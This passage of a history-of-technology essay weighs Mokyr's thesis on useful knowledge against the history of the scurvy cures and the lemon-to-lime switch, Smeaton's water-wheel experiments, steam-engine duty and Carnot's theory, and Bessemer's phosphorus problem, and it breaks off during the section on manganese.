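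Lind (1753) reported in *A Treatise of the Scurvy* that the men who took vinegar, sea water or the paste showed no remarkable change. Those who took vitriol had cleaner mouths but no other benefit. Lind had also seen a marine named Walsh develop scurvy after taking vitriol for three weeks. He therefore had good reason to think that acid alone did not cure scurvy.

The trial has obvious weaknesses. Lind tested each treatment on only two men and did not state how he assigned them. Milne (2012), in *Who was James Lind, and what exactly did he achieve?*, reports that some historians suspect Lind invented the trial, because his patients do not appear on the ship's sick list. Hughes (1975), in *James Lind and the Cure of Scurvy*, calls the trial "controlled empiricism", since Lind apparently picked six remedies that ships' surgeons were already using. If he had picked six from a popular manual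 by the preacher John Wesley, they might all have contained vitamin C. Every patient would then have recovered, and Lind would have learned little about what the remedies had in common.

Even after his trial, Lind thought scurvy was a disease of faulty digestion and excretion, and that foul air and lack of exercise contributed to it. His account of the trial fills four pages of a 450-page book. Milne and Chalmers (2004), in *Documenting the evidence*, counted 117 mentions of oranges or lemons in the book, far more than of any other treatment in the trial, but found that readers could not tell whether he thought fruit mattered more than fresh air. By 1772 he had treated hundreds of patients with lemon juice but still thought confinement was a main cause of the disease's severity on long voyages. Bartholomew (2002), in *James Lind's Treatise of the Scurvy (1753)*, finds that scurvy baffled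 him.

Lind's attempt to make the cure practical shows what he was missing. Fruit spoils at sea, so he told surgeons to heat orange or lemon juice for several hours until it thickened into a syrup, or "rob", which he said would stay effective for years. Hughes made rob from 25 oranges this way. Heating destroyed half the vitamin C, and after 28 days in storage only 13 percent of the original amount was left. By his figures, one small orange supplied about 15 milligrams of vitamin C when fresh and about 2 milligrams as month-old rob. A sailor needs perhaps 5 to 10 milligrams a day to prevent scurvy, so he would have had to swallow the rob from three to five oranges every day.

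Because it still tasted sour, Lind could have detected this loss only by testing the rob on men with scurvy. His other suggestions were worse sources of vitamin C. Hughes found none in gooseberries that he had bottled by Lind's method and stored for five weeks, and none in commercial pickled onions.

### How limes replaced lemons

The Navy eventually adopted lemon juice because it worked, without agreeing on why. In 1794 HMS *Suffolk* sailed from England to Madras in 23 weeks with a daily ration of lemon juice for every man, and according to Chick, nobody died or got scurvy. The physician Gilbert Blane and his colleagues persuaded the Admiralty to approve a general issue in 1795, and each sailor received an ounce a day after two weeks at sea. The naval hospital at Haslar admitted 1,457 scurvy patients in 1780 and two between 1806 and 1810.

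This is a very large benefit from a technique with a narrow base, and it is fair evidence for the view that explanations matter less than Mokyr thinks. The ration was safe as long as the Navy kept buying the same fruit. But changing the fruit safely required knowing which property of a lemon cures scurvy. A lemon is sour, fresh and juicy, and it resembles a lime.

BlueSci's *Forgotten Knowledge* reports a popular belief that any acid could replace citrus fruit as a cure for scurvy, despite Lind's results with vinegar and vitriol. Limes seemed more acidic than lemons, so people who held this belief would have expected limes to work at least as well and had no reason to compare the two fruits on patients before switching.

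The mistake of replacing lemons with limes was easier to make because sailors and officials called the juice of both fruits "lime juice." The Navy's records often used that name for the juice that had ended scurvy, so when the Navy began buying West Indian limes in the second half of the nineteenth century, it appeared to be continuing a proven policy. This confusion might have caused the switch even if nobody had believed that acid cured scurvy, and it is better documented than the acid theory's influence on Navy purchasing. The theory at least made the substitution look harmless to anyone who noticed it.

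In 1918 Harriette Chick and her colleagues at the Lister Institute in London measured how much protection against scurvy was lost when limes replaced lemons. In *The relative content of antiscorbutic principle in limes and lemons*, they reported that fresh lime juice was about a quarter as strong as lemon juice and that preserved lime juice was useless. Fresh lemon juice contains about 45 milligrams of vitamin C per 100 millilitres, so an ounce supplies roughly 13 milligrams, a little more than a sailor needs. An ounce of fresh lime juice, at a quarter of that strength, supplies about 3 milligrams, which is too little.

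Hardly anyone noticed at the time, because scurvy can take four to eight months to appear on a bad diet and steamships had shortened most voyages. Sailors were also eating better. Armston-Sheret (2024), in *Nourishing food, clean air and exercise*, points out that these changes made it hard to tell whether lime juice worked. The Navy would find out only on a long voyage to a place without fresh food.

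### Scurvy in the Arctic

In 1875 the Navy sent HMS *Alert* and HMS *Discovery* towards the North Pole under George Nares. The crews drank an ounce of lime juice a day through the winter. In April 1876 they set out across the ice with sledges, and scurvy broke out almost at once. The sledging parties had 58 of the 60 cases, as the chemist and politician Lyon Playfair told Parliament in a debate printed in Hansard as *Navy Report of the Arctic Committee*.

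An Admiralty committee blamed the early outbreak on Nares's decision to leave lime juice out of the sledge rations, according to a parliamentary question recorded in Hansard in June 1877. Nares left it out because it was heavy and froze solid, melting it took fuel and time, and he had doubled the men's ration for a while before they left. But according to Freeze Frame, an archive of polar photographs, diaries mention lime juice on the sledges, and one member of Parliament said that a Captain Markham had taken several bottles.

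The timing does not fit the committee's explanation. The northern party had scurvy after about 10 days, the eastern party after 17 and the western after 27. Playfair himself said that scurvy took about six weeks to appear on a ship with a poor diet, and Chick's group later put the delay at several months. The men must have been running short of vitamin C all winter, while drinking their lime juice. Heavy work on the sledges then caused symptoms to appear.

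Playfair urged the Navy to try Lind's concentrated juice, made into lozenges that soldiers could carry in their pockets. He mentioned newer ways of evaporating juice at moderate temperatures, which might have preserved more of the vitamin, but he proposed to concentrate lime juice, which was weak to begin with. 130 years after Lind's trial, he had no better way than Lind of knowing whether the lozenges would work.

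An earlier expedition could have corrected the mistake. HMS *Investigator* went to the Arctic in 1850 with juice from lemons, and its crew stayed free of scurvy for more than two years, some of that time on reduced rations. *Naval Hygiene and Scurvy*, an 1859 notice of a book by the ship's surgeon, Alexander Armstrong, credits this to many hygienic measures, including dry decks, daily sea-bathing and cheerfulness. Armstrong valued the juice too, but nobody could tell which measures had mattered. The Admiralty's committee might have found the cause in 1877 if it had compared the two expeditions' juices, but it had no reason to do so because both went by the same name.

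### Tainted meat

After the Nares expedition, more doctors doubted that lime juice prevented scurvy, and they were largely right about the lime juice then in use. Unfortunately, many of them also began to doubt the old explanation that scurvy came from a lack of fresh vegetable food. One alternative explanation was that it came from ptomaine, a poison that decaying meat supposedly produced.

This theory fitted some facts better than the lime-juice theory did. In the 1890s the explorer Frederick Jackson spent three years in the Arctic. His party on land ate fresh bear meat and escaped scurvy, while the crew of their ship ate tinned and salted meat, took lime juice, and got scurvy. Jackson concluded that badly preserved meat was the cause. The land party escaped scurvy because fresh meat contains a little vitamin C, most of which is destroyed by preserving. But nobody could have learned that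 from his evidence, since the men who avoided tainted meat also ate fresh meat.

The theory influenced the planning of Robert Falcon Scott's Antarctic expedition of 1901. A committee first chaired by Joseph Lister, the pioneer of antiseptic surgery, ruled out salt meat as too dangerous. The organizers looked for an analyst to test the tinned food, and members of the committee ate samples. Scurvy broke out anyway in 1902. Scott's men recovered after they switched to fresh seal meat, which again seemed to confirm that the tins were at fault.

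Knowledge of the old cure survived. *The Lime-Juice Ration* (1900) still calls the value of vegetable food and lime juice an "article of medical faith", and quotes a standard textbook that recommends fresh vegetables and fruit as the only certain prevention. Popular accounts in which everyone forgot the cure are therefore exaggerated. The Navy had lost a reliable supply of the right juice, and doctors were no longer confident in the correct explanation.

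### Guinea pigs

In 1907 the Norwegian scientists Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich published the first animal experiments on scurvy. Their government had asked for help with a disease on its ships that people took for a form of beriberi, another illness caused by poor diet. Holst and Frølich fed guinea pigs only grain, and the animals developed loose teeth, bleeding and damaged bones, much like human patients. Fresh cabbage, carrots or fruit juice prevented and cured the disease.

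Holst and Frølich were lucky to have chosen guinea pigs. Most mammals make their own vitamin C, as *Vitamin C and Infections* explains, but guinea pigs and primates cannot. If they had used rats, the grain diet would not have caused scurvy, and they might have concluded that diet was not to blame.

Scientists could now measure the strength of a remedy in the laboratory, without waiting for a ship's crew to fall ill. During the First World War, Chick's group gave guinea pigs different amounts of each food and recorded the smallest dose that protected them. They also gave a monkey a small daily ration of fresh lime juice. It developed severe scurvy, and they then cured it with the same amount of lemon juice. Together with the earlier results from Lind's trial, their findings show that acidity is a poor predictor of whether a remedy cures scurvy.

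| Remedy | Sour? | Effect on scurvy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilute sulphuric acid | Yes | No cure | Lind |
| Vinegar | Yes | No cure | Lind |
| Fresh lemon juice | Yes | Strong | Chick |
| Fresh lime juice | Yes | About a quarter as strong as lemon | Chick |
| Preserved lime juice | Yes | None that the tests could detect | Chick |
| Raw cabbage | No | About as strong as lemon juice, weight for weight | Chick |

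The tests also helped explain older failures. Dried cabbage lost more than 93 percent of its strength within three weeks. That is why a large shipment of dried herbs from Vienna did nothing for an Austrian army in Hungary in the early eighteenth century, when thousands of soldiers died of scurvy. The tests also led to a usable new supply. Dry peas and lentils do not prevent scurvy, but sprouted ones do, and an army can carry the dry seeds anywhere. A Mr. Young of the Navy had recommended sprouted beans and peas in 1782, with little effect. Once scientists had measurements to support the idea, British doctors used sprouted beans to cure mild scurvy in Serbia.

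Nobody yet knew what the protective substance was. Albert Szent-Györgyi, a Hungarian biochemist, isolated it in the late 1920s without recognizing it as the cure for scurvy. In 1932 Charles Glen King and William Waugh obtained it from lemon juice, and Norman Haworth worked out its structure soon afterwards, so chemists could measure and manufacture it directly. But experiments on guinea pigs had already exposed the lime-juice mistake in 1918. A naval surgeon with enough scurvy patients could have compared limes with lemons in 1860 without any chemistry, though he would first have needed to suspect that two sour juices with the same name might differ.

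## Water wheels and steam engines: improvement before theory

Water wheels and steam engines are the hardest historical case for Mokyr's thesis, because engineers greatly improved both before anyone had a sound theory of either. Between 1769 and 1840, they increased the work a good steam engine did per bushel of coal more than tenfold, but physicists did not work out the theory of heat engines until around 1850. Mathematicians did have a theory of water wheels, but it was wrong.

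### Smeaton's model wheel

In an undershot wheel, a stream strikes paddles at the bottom. In an overshot wheel, water pours into buckets near the top and its weight carries them down. In 1704 the French mathematician Antoine Parent calculated the most an undershot wheel could deliver. He assumed that the push on a paddle depends on the square of the water's speed relative to it. If the water moves at speed $V$ and the paddle at speed $v$, the power is then proportional to $(V-v)^2 v$, which is greatest when $v = V/3$. At that speed the push is $4/9$ of the push on a stationary paddle, so the wheel delivers

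$$\frac{4}{9} \times \frac{1}{3} = \frac{4}{27}$$

of the stream's power, or about 15 percent.

John Smeaton, an instrument maker from Leeds who became an engineer, built a model to measure how much work water wheels do. His *An Experimental Enquiry concerning the Natural Powers of Water and Wind* (1759) describes a wheel about two feet across, with a hand pump that kept the water in a cistern at a constant height. A sluice let the water out through an opening that stayed the same size during each trial, and the turning wheel wound up a cord that lifted a pan of weights. Between trials he varied the height of the water, the size of the opening and the load. In one set of trials the wheel made 45 turns a minute with 4 pounds in the pan, 30 with 8 pounds and 16½ with 11 pounds, and it stopped with 12. Multiplying weight by turns gives 180, 240 and 181½, so the wheel did the most work per minute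 with 8 pounds.

Friction made the water's speed hard to measure. Smeaton wound the cord the other way, so that the weight helped turn the wheel, and adjusted the weight until the wheel turned equally fast with and without water. The weight then cancelled the friction exactly, and the rim moved at the water's speed.

With the best load, the model delivered 32 percent of the water's power, more than twice Parent's figure. Smeaton got between 28 and 32 percent in 27 sets of trials and concluded that a large undershot wheel could deliver about a third. He also saw that the theory failed because it described a wheel in an open river, where water can escape around the paddle. A mill's wheel sits in a narrow channel, where the water piles up against the paddle and has to move with it.

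Smeaton then fitted an overshot wheel of the same diameter. In sixteen sets of trials, it delivered about two thirds of the water's power, twice as much as the undershot wheel. A person "reasoning without experiment", he wrote, might expect a given amount of water falling a given height to do the same work on any wheel. He thought the wheels differed because water loses part of its power in changing shape when it hits a paddle, and loses much less when it sinks slowly in a bucket.

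With that explanation, Smeaton could estimate the performance of wheels he had not tested. Water strikes a breastshot wheel partway up its side and then rides down in the buckets. Smeaton treated such a wheel as an undershot for the first part of the fall and an overshot for the rest. By his ratios, if the whole fall is ten feet and the water strikes the wheel four feet down, the wheel delivers a third of the power from those four feet and four fifths of the power from the other six, or about 61 percent of the total. If the water strikes it only one foot down, it delivers about 75 percent. A millwright could therefore compare two designs before building either.

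Parent's theory did even worse with windmills. He had calculated that flat sails should stand at 55 degrees to the axle, but when Smeaton tried that angle on a model, it gave the lowest output of all the sails in his table. The angles millwrights most often used, between 72 and 75 degrees, gave almost 50% more, and the best-shaped sails of the same area gave twice as much as Parent's. The millwrights could not have explained why their angles worked better than his.

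Smeaton warned that a careless experimenter would find a model "more apt to lead us from the truth" than towards it. He had finished most of his model experiments by 1753 but held them back for six years until he had tried the results in real mills. According to Mills Archive's *John Smeaton F.R.S. (1724–1792)* (2022), he designed 54 watermills and pioneered the use of iron in their wheels.

Koschnick (2026), in *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?*, cites earlier historians' estimates that traditional water wheels were roughly 30 to 40 percent efficient and improved ones 60 to 80 percent. Part of that rise comes from comparing different types of wheel. Overshot wheels were already ancient in 1759, and Smeaton's contribution was to establish how much better they were and how fast to run them. The improved group also includes an undershot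 wheel with curved blades that Jean-Victor Poncelet designed in the 1820s, when he could work from theory that Jean-Charles de Borda had published in the 1760s.

Smeaton's work was more than tinkering. He measured power as weight multiplied by height, and he used a known rule relating the speed of a water jet to the height of the water behind it. Koschnick also cites the historian Terry Reynolds's view that the mathematicians' predictions, though usually wrong, gave engineers definite questions to test. So by the time he finished, Smeaton had a fairly wide base of knowledge in Mokyr's sense, much of which he had built himself in two years with a pump and a pan of weights.

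### Steam before Watt

Thomas Newcomen, a Devon ironmonger, had a working steam engine at a coal mine near Dudley by 1712. Steam filled a cylinder under a piston, and a spray of cold water condensed it. This left a partial vacuum, so the weight of the atmosphere pushed the piston down and worked a pump. The idea would have been hard to arrive at a century earlier, when scholars still taught that nature abhors a vacuum. They expected suction pumps to lift water to any height, but the pumps failed at about ten metres. The explanation, that air has weight, dates from the 1640s. Newcomen may have known little of this research, but building his engine probably required some understanding of why it worked.

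Engineers measured an engine's fuel economy by its *duty*, the number of pounds of water it could raise one foot with a bushel of coal. A bushel of good coal contains very roughly a billion foot-pounds of energy, so an engine with a duty of 10 million used about 1 percent of the coal's energy to lift water. The figures below are approximate because the weight of a bushel and the conditions of measurement varied.

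| Engine | Duty (millions) | Share of the coal's energy |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomen engines near Newcastle, average, 1769 | 5.6 | 0.6% |
| Smeaton's engine at Long Benton, 1772 | 9.5 | 1% |
| Watt's engines, late 1770s | 20 | 2% |
| Watt's best engines, 1790s | 27 | 3% |
| Best Cornish engines, 1811 | 20 | 2% |
| Best Cornish engines, 1840 | 90 | 9% |

Newcomen's engine improved little in its first half-century. Many owners had little reason to improve it, because a coal mine could burn small coal that it could not easily sell. Cornwall's tin and copper mines had a better reason, since their coal came from Wales by sea and was taxed. Cornish Mining WHS's *Engineers and inventors* calls the engines "something of a false hope" there at first. When Parliament lifted the tax on coal for mine engines, the owners responded to the lower price by installing more engines of the same wasteful kind,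 "in great numbers" according to William Pole's *A treatise on the cornish pumping engine* (1844).

Smeaton applied his water-wheel method to steam. He surveyed the engines around Newcastle, which gave the 1769 average, and built a small experimental engine at his home. In more than a hundred trials, he changed one feature at a time. The engine he then built at Long Benton used Newcomen's principle with better proportions and workmanship, and did about 70 percent more work per bushel of coal than the average engine in his survey.

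### What Watt took from Black

In the winter of 1763, James Watt was repairing a model Newcomen engine for the University of Glasgow, where he worked as an instrument maker. The model ran out of steam after a few strokes. Watt found by measurement that each stroke used several times as much steam as the cylinder could hold. The cold spray that condensed the steam also chilled the cylinder, and much of the steam for the next stroke then condensed on the cold metal.

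Watt also found that steam could heat about six times its own weight of cold water to boiling point. This puzzled him, and he asked Joseph Black, who taught chemistry at the university. Black had discovered that water absorbs a lot of heat when it turns to steam, without getting hotter, and gives it back when the steam condenses. He called this latent heat. It explained why wasting steam used up so much fuel, and why the engine needed so much cold water.

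In 1765 Watt thought of condensing the steam in a separate vessel, so that the cylinder could stay hot and the condenser cold. Later in life he wrote that the theory of latent heat had not suggested this to him, but that he owed a good deal to Black's knowledge and to his example in reasoning and experimenting. That seems fair, since Watt measured the wasted steam and traced it to the cold cylinder himself, and Black told him why the waste used so much fuel. Mokyr treats Watt as the model of an inventor with close ties to the best scientists of his time.

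Watt's contrast with Smeaton is better evidence for Mokyr than his friendship with Black. Smeaton could vary the proportions of Newcomen's engine, but every version had to heat and cool the same cylinder. He came close to the best engine possible with that layout. Watt asked where the heat went, and the answer led him to a different layout that roughly doubled Smeaton's figure. Watt also depended on craftsmanship. Mokyr notes that the ironmaster John Wilkinson, whose workers could bore a cylinder accurately, was indispensable to Watt's success.

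Pole's treatise lists several more of Watt's improvements, and the one that mattered most for fuel was expansion. Instead of letting steam into the cylinder for the whole stroke, the engine closes the valve early, and the steam already inside keeps pushing as it expands. If the valve closes after a fraction $1/r$ of the stroke, and pressure falls in proportion as volume grows (Boyle's law, from the 1660s), each pound of steam does

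$$1 + \ln r$$

times as much work as it would without expansion. Closing the valve a quarter of the way through gives about 2.4 times as much. Watt used the same law in his 1782 patent to estimate the gain.

In practice Watt gained much less from expansion, because his steam was barely above atmospheric pressure. Steam at 15 pounds per square inch that expands fourfold ends below 4 pounds, which does little more than overcome friction and the pressure left in the condenser. Steam that starts at 55 pounds ends at nearly 14 after the same expansion. An engine needs high pressure to benefit much from expansion, but Watt distrusted high pressure because it could burst boilers.

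### The Cornish reports

After Watt's patent ran out in 1800 and his firm withdrew from Cornwall, nobody looked after the engines as carefully, and duty fell. In 1811 a group of Cornish mine owners began paying Joel Lean, a respected mine engineer, to publish a monthly report on the county's pumping engines. *Lean's Engine Reporter* gave each engine's duty, its technical details and how its operators ran it. A counter in a locked box recorded the strokes, so that nobody could exaggerate. By 1840 the best duty had risen from about 20 million to about 90 million, and the average had roughly tripled.

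Nuvolari argues in *Data for engineering design* that these reports were the main reason. An engine's duty depended on the boiler, the steam pressure, the valves and the pump rods in the shaft, and changing one of them often required changing the others. Some faults appeared only after months of running day and night. An engineer working alone might have only a few engines to learn from in ten years. With the reports, he could see which of the county's dozens of designs performed best, copy it and change something.

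The Cornish also largely stopped patenting. By Nuvolari's count, Cornwall's share of British steam-engine patents fell from 9.4 percent before 1813 to 0.9 percent from then until 1852, while its engineers were developing the best pumping engines in the country. Arthur Woolf had tried to charge royalties on an engine he patented in 1804, but most mines waited for the patent to expire. He did not patent the much better valve he invented in 1823. Samuel Grose also left his method of insulating engines unpatented in 1826, against a friend's advice. Investors usually held shares in several mines, so they were likely to profit from a better engine anywhere in the county.

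Shared knowledge may not explain all of the gain. The reports also gave engineers a strong motive to do well, because mine managers hired them one job at a time and a good published duty figure advertised their work. Richard Trevithick and Woolf also brought high-pressure steam to Cornish pumping at almost the same time as the reports began, so it is hard to say how far duty would have risen with high pressure but no *Reporter*. But the reports did help engineers find out which high-pressure designs worked, at a time when, as Nuvolari says, no established theory could explain how much fuel high pressure and expansion saved.

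### A false ceiling

Engineers elsewhere did not believe the Cornish figures. In 1838 the engineer G. H. Palmer used the caloric theory, which held that heat is a fluid, to calculate that no steam engine could exceed a duty of 44 million. The best Cornish engines were already doing about twice that. Palmer did not doubt the Cornish engineers' sincerity, but he refused to accept figures "surpassing the limits Nature has assigned steam to perform". In 1839 Robert Armstrong, who defended Lancashire practice, called the figures "gross exaggerations". Most British engineers outside Cornwall kept to Watt's low-pressure design until at least the late 1840s.

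This fits what Mokyr says about tightness. Lancashire engineers had access to the Cornish results, but without an explanation many did not believe them. Cheap coal is a competing explanation, since it meant Lancashire mill owners had less to gain from saving fuel, and they also had some reason to fear high-pressure boilers. Disbelief and cheap coal probably both played a part, because the price of coal can explain why a mill owner kept his old engine but not why Palmer thought the new one was impossible.

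The episode also shows that a false base can discourage improvement. A Cornish engineer with good records and no theory of heat could keep improving his engine, but anyone who trusted Palmer's calculation had a reason to stop at 44 million.

### Carnot and the debt to steam

Sadi Carnot, a French engineer, had published a much better theory in 1824. According to Mokyr, he was prompted by the difference in fuel economy between Woolf's high-pressure engines and Watt's low-pressure ones. Carnot argued that an engine produces work by letting heat pass from something hot to something cold, and that the most work it can get from a given amount of heat depends only on the two temperatures. In its later form, with temperatures measured from absolute zero, the largest share of heat that can become work is

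$$1 - \frac{T_{\text{cold}}}{T_{\text{hot}}}.$$

With a condenser at 40 °C, the limit is 17 percent for steam at 105 °C, about right for a low-pressure engine, and 25 percent for steam at 142 °C, as in a Cornish engine. The higher limit corresponds to a duty of around 250 million. Carnot therefore explained why high pressure helps (steam at high pressure is hotter) and showed that engines were still far below the limit. He reached this sound result even though he started from the same false premise that misled Palmer, that heat is a fluid.

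Few people noticed Carnot's book at first. In the 1840s James Joule measured how much heat a given amount of work produces. Rudolf Clausius reconciled Joule's results with Carnot's around 1850, which began thermodynamics as a science. William Rankine's *Manual of the Steam Engine* explained the new science to engineers in 1859. By then steam engines already had the separate condenser, expansion, high pressure and Woolf's arrangement of two cylinders in series.

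The biochemist L. J. Henderson is usually credited with the remark that science owes more to the steam engine than the steam engine owes to science. This is hard to dispute for the period before 1850. Mokyr accepts that the engine influenced science and treats this as half of a feedback loop. Engines built with little theory gave physicists a puzzle, and the physicists' answer then helped engineers. He says that Rankine's manual led to "a host of improvements in actual engines", but he doesn't give the examples needed to support this second half of the loop.

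Thermodynamics did help engineers design better machines, though the best examples are not steam engines. From the 1850s, Rankine's friend John Elder built two-cylinder ship engines that burned roughly a third less coal than their rivals. Elder used the new theory to understand how steam lost heat inside the cylinders, but the basic layout was fifty years old. Theory contributed more to Carl von Linde's refrigerators of the 1870s, because he designed them from a thermodynamic analysis of how much work cooling should take. In the 1890s, Rudolf Diesel set out to build the ideal engine that Carnot had described. He had to give up much of the plan, but his engine of 1897 turned about 26 percent of its fuel's energy into work, nearly three times the share for the best Cornish engines. A designer could hardly have reached Diesel's engine by making small changes to a Cornish one.

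### Does a table count as understanding?

Mokyr answers the case of the steam engine by defining the epistemic base broadly. His example is a table that Henry Beighton published in 1718, which Mokyr describes as a calculation of the engine needed to raise any quantity of water from 48 to 440 hogsheads an hour, from depths of 15 to 100 yards. The lecturer John Desaguliers reprinted the table in his widely read textbook and remarked that it agreed with every experiment since 1717.

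The table is a weak example for his purpose. It let a mine owner order an engine of the right size, but it did not cover how much coal the engine would burn or where the heat went. Engineers had it for about fifty years, during which fuel economy hardly improved. If any reliable table widened the epistemic base in the way his thesis requires, the steam engine should have improved noticeably in the 1720s and 1730s.

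Mokyr's reply works better with other measurements, although critics complain that such a broad definition cannot be refuted. Smeaton did his survey and trials just before he built the engine at Long Benton. Watt measured his wasted steam before he thought of the condenser, and the long rise in Cornish duty began soon after the first reports. In all three cases, we can date the new knowledge from notebooks and publications rather than from the engine's performance. All three sets of measurements concerned the use of steam or fuel, which then improved. The steam engine is therefore strong evidence against the idea that fast improvement needs a scientific theory, and weak evidence for the idea that it needs reliable knowledge of the right quantities.

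The periods when improvement slowed give Mokyr's thesis less support. Between Watt's best engines and 1811, the main obstacles seem to have been poor upkeep and, until 1800, a patent that stopped others from building on his design. Nuvolari finds that the rapid Cornish gains ended around 1846, at roughly a third of the limit set by Carnot's formula. That might be the ceiling Mokyr predicts for people with good records but no theory, though high pressure was also straining valves, beams and pump rods, which would have been a problem even for an engineer who knew thermodynamics. The theory arrived within a few years, but no comparable rise followed in Cornwall, where copper mining soon declined.

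The steam engine counts against Mokyr's claim that poorly understood techniques stay isolated. Before Carnot published anything, engineers had adapted a mine pump to drive cotton mills, riverboats and locomotives. They could do this because a mechanic can see what each part of an engine does, even if he has no idea what heat is. Appert and Jenner lacked this advantage, since Appert could not see what was alive in his jars, nor Jenner what cowpox had in common with smallpox.

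## Bessemer steel: a process that failed when the ore changed

Like Appert with his jars, ironmasters could not see what was in their molten iron. Pig iron, which comes out of a blast furnace, contains about 4 percent carbon and is hard and brittle. Wrought iron contains almost no carbon and is tough and soft. Steel lies in between, with 0.15 to 1.70 percent according to Bishop's *The Beginnings of Cheap Steel*.

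### What chemists knew in 1786

In 1786 the French scientists Gaspard Monge, Claude-Louis Berthollet and Alexandre Vandermonde published a celebrated paper on the chemistry of steel, which established the importance of carbon. Mokyr concedes that the paper led to no immediate advances in technology. He quotes the historian J. R. Harris, who judged it "incomprehensible except to those who already knew how to make steel". During the French Revolution the government had the same three men write a 34-page pamphlet on steelmaking and distributed 15,000 copies. Harris suspects that relying heavily on scientists may have harmed French steelmaking.

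Mokyr finds this exaggerated. He answers that progress would have been hard without knowing that carbon content determines the character of steel, and that British reference books were citing the paper by the 1820s. Both men may be right. A steelmaker in 1790 had no quick way to measure carbon, so the discovery changed little of what he did. It became useful seventy years later, when somebody had a process that burned carbon out within minutes and had to decide how much to leave in. Even then, carbon was only part of what a steelmaker needed to know.

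### Iron without fuel

Henry Bessemer was a professional inventor from outside the iron trade who wanted a stronger metal for guns. In August 1856 he told a scientific meeting at Cheltenham that he could turn pig iron into malleable iron or steel by blowing cold air through it, without fuel. Ironmasters made wrought iron by puddling, in which a workman stirred molten pig iron in a furnace, producing about 500 pounds in two hours. Bessemer claimed his process could produce 800 pounds in thirty minutes. He said Sheffield's steelmakers needed two weeks to turn pig iron into a 40- or 50-pound crucible of cast steel.

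The air burns impurities out of the iron, and the burning keeps the metal liquid:

$$\mathrm{Si + O_2 \rightarrow SiO_2} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{2C + O_2 \rightarrow 2CO}$$

The silica joins the slag, the layer of molten waste on top of the iron, and the carbon monoxide escapes and burns at the mouth of the vessel. A kilogram of silicon gives roughly three and a half times as much heat as a kilogram of carbon burned to carbon monoxide, so the process needs pig iron with about 2 percent silicon, a figure from Kiel University's *Steel Revolution*.

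Phosphorus burns too, but its oxide is acidic and stays in the slag only if it combines with a base. Bessemer's slag and the lining of his vessel, called a converter, were largely silica, which is also acidic. The hot metal therefore removed the oxygen from the oxide, and the phosphorus returned to the iron.

The analyses below show the result. They compare a Swedish pig iron made for Bessemer converters with a gun that Bessemer made from Swedish pig iron. The two samples come from different batches, so only the large differences between them are meaningful.

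| Element | Swedish pig iron (%) | Bessemer's gun (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon | 4.5 | 0.014 |
| Silicon | 0.85 | 0.004 |
| Manganese | 1.9 | none |
| Phosphorus | 0.031 | 0.047 |
| Sulphur | 0.010 | 0.052 |

The blast removes nearly all the carbon, silicon and manganese. It does not usefully reduce phosphorus, which makes steel brittle when cold, or sulphur, which makes it crack when hot. This did not matter in Sweden, where the ores contained very little of either.

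### The licensees' iron

Two weeks after *The Times* printed Bessemer's paper, two trustees of the Dowlais ironworks in Wales visited him. Their chemist, Edward Riley, had already tried the process in a makeshift converter he built in a shed. They paid £10,000 for a licence. Within a month of the announcement Bessemer had sold £27,000 worth of licences, and he planned to favour one manufacturer in each major iron district.

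The licensees' converters at Dowlais, Manchester, Butterley and Glasgow all produced bad metal because their ordinary pig iron was full of phosphorus. By luck, Bessemer had used iron that contained little of it. When he asked a London founder for a few tons of pig iron, the founder sent the grey iron from Blaenavon in Wales that he happened to be using, and Bessemer "accepted it simply as pig iron". As with the Navy's lemons and limes, one name covered two different materials, but people discovered the mistake much sooner from brittle iron than from scurvy.

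Bessemer later gave a second reason. He had lined his London converter with clay or firebrick, while the licensees used more siliceous materials that kept the phosphorus in the metal. This explanation is doubtful, because firebrick is mostly silica and alumina and could not have absorbed much phosphorus. He also wrote it after others had shown that the lining mattered.

The ironmasters had used phosphoric pig iron for decades without trouble because puddling removes most of the phosphorus. Lowthian Bell, a leading British metallurgist, later estimated the share at nine-tenths. A puddling furnace is cooler than a converter, and its slag is rich in iron oxide, which holds phosphorus. An ironmaster could sell good bar iron without knowing that his furnace removed phosphorus. Bessemer then replaced puddling with a process that didn't remove it, and neither he nor his customers noticed until the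 bars broke.

### What the analyses found

Bessemer hired a chemistry professor, Dr. Henry, to analyse everything that went into the converter and everything that came out. Chemists at the Royal Arsenal in Woolwich also tested his early products and found that the process removed silicon but not phosphorus or sulphur. The cause was soon clear, but a cure was much harder to find. Bessemer passed hydrogen and other gases through the metal and tried metallic oxides, alkaline salts and many fluxes (materials that help form a slag). After about a year and a half, he had spent thousands of pounds with almost no success.

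He then bought pure pig iron from Sweden to test whether the process would work without phosphorus, and it did. He turned pig iron that cost £7 a ton into steel that sold for £50 to £60. The trial showed that the converter itself was sound, but it did not perfectly isolate the effect of phosphorus, because Swedish pig iron was also low in sulphur and often rich in manganese.

Bessemer needed a British source of good iron, or his process would remain dependent on Swedish imports. *Bessemer Steel and Colonel Eardley Wilmot*, a chapter of his autobiography, describes how he looked for one. His analyses showed that the hematite ores of Cumberland and Lancashire were nearly free of phosphorus, yet the pig iron made from them contained a lot. He took samples of the coke, limestone and ore at the Workington works but could not explain the difference. He found the cause when he passed a heap of slag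 beside a railway siding. The company sent some of its ore to Staffordshire, where puddlers lined their furnaces with it. The ore absorbed phosphorus from their iron and came back as slag, which Workington used as a flux, contaminating the iron it made from some of the purest ore in the country.

Henry worked out new furnace charges that used shale instead of the slag. Bessemer promised to buy the first 100 tons of iron whatever its quality, and the iron was good enough for steel. Ironmasters went on selling this grade as "Bessemer pig".

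In 1856 Bessemer sold his process by district without any way of knowing which districts could use it. Two or three years later he could judge an ore from a laboratory sample before anyone had smelted it. The converter still worked in much the same way, but he now knew what conditions it needed. This clearly illustrates Mokyr's claim that people who know why a technique works can adapt it more easily to new circumstances.

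### Manganese

Phosphorus was not the only fault. A blast strong enough to burn out the carbon also leaves oxygen in the metal as iron oxide, and steel with too much of it crumbles under the hammer when hot. Robert Mushet, a metallurgist in the Forest of Dean, patented a remedy in September 1856, which was to add manganese after the blow:

$$\mathrm{FeO + Mn \rightarrow Fe + MnO}$$

The manganese oxide passes into the slag. Steelmakers usually added the manganese as spiegeleisen, a pig iron that also contains carbon. The operator could therefore burn out nearly all the carbon and then put back a measured amount, instead of having to stop the blow at exactly the right moment.

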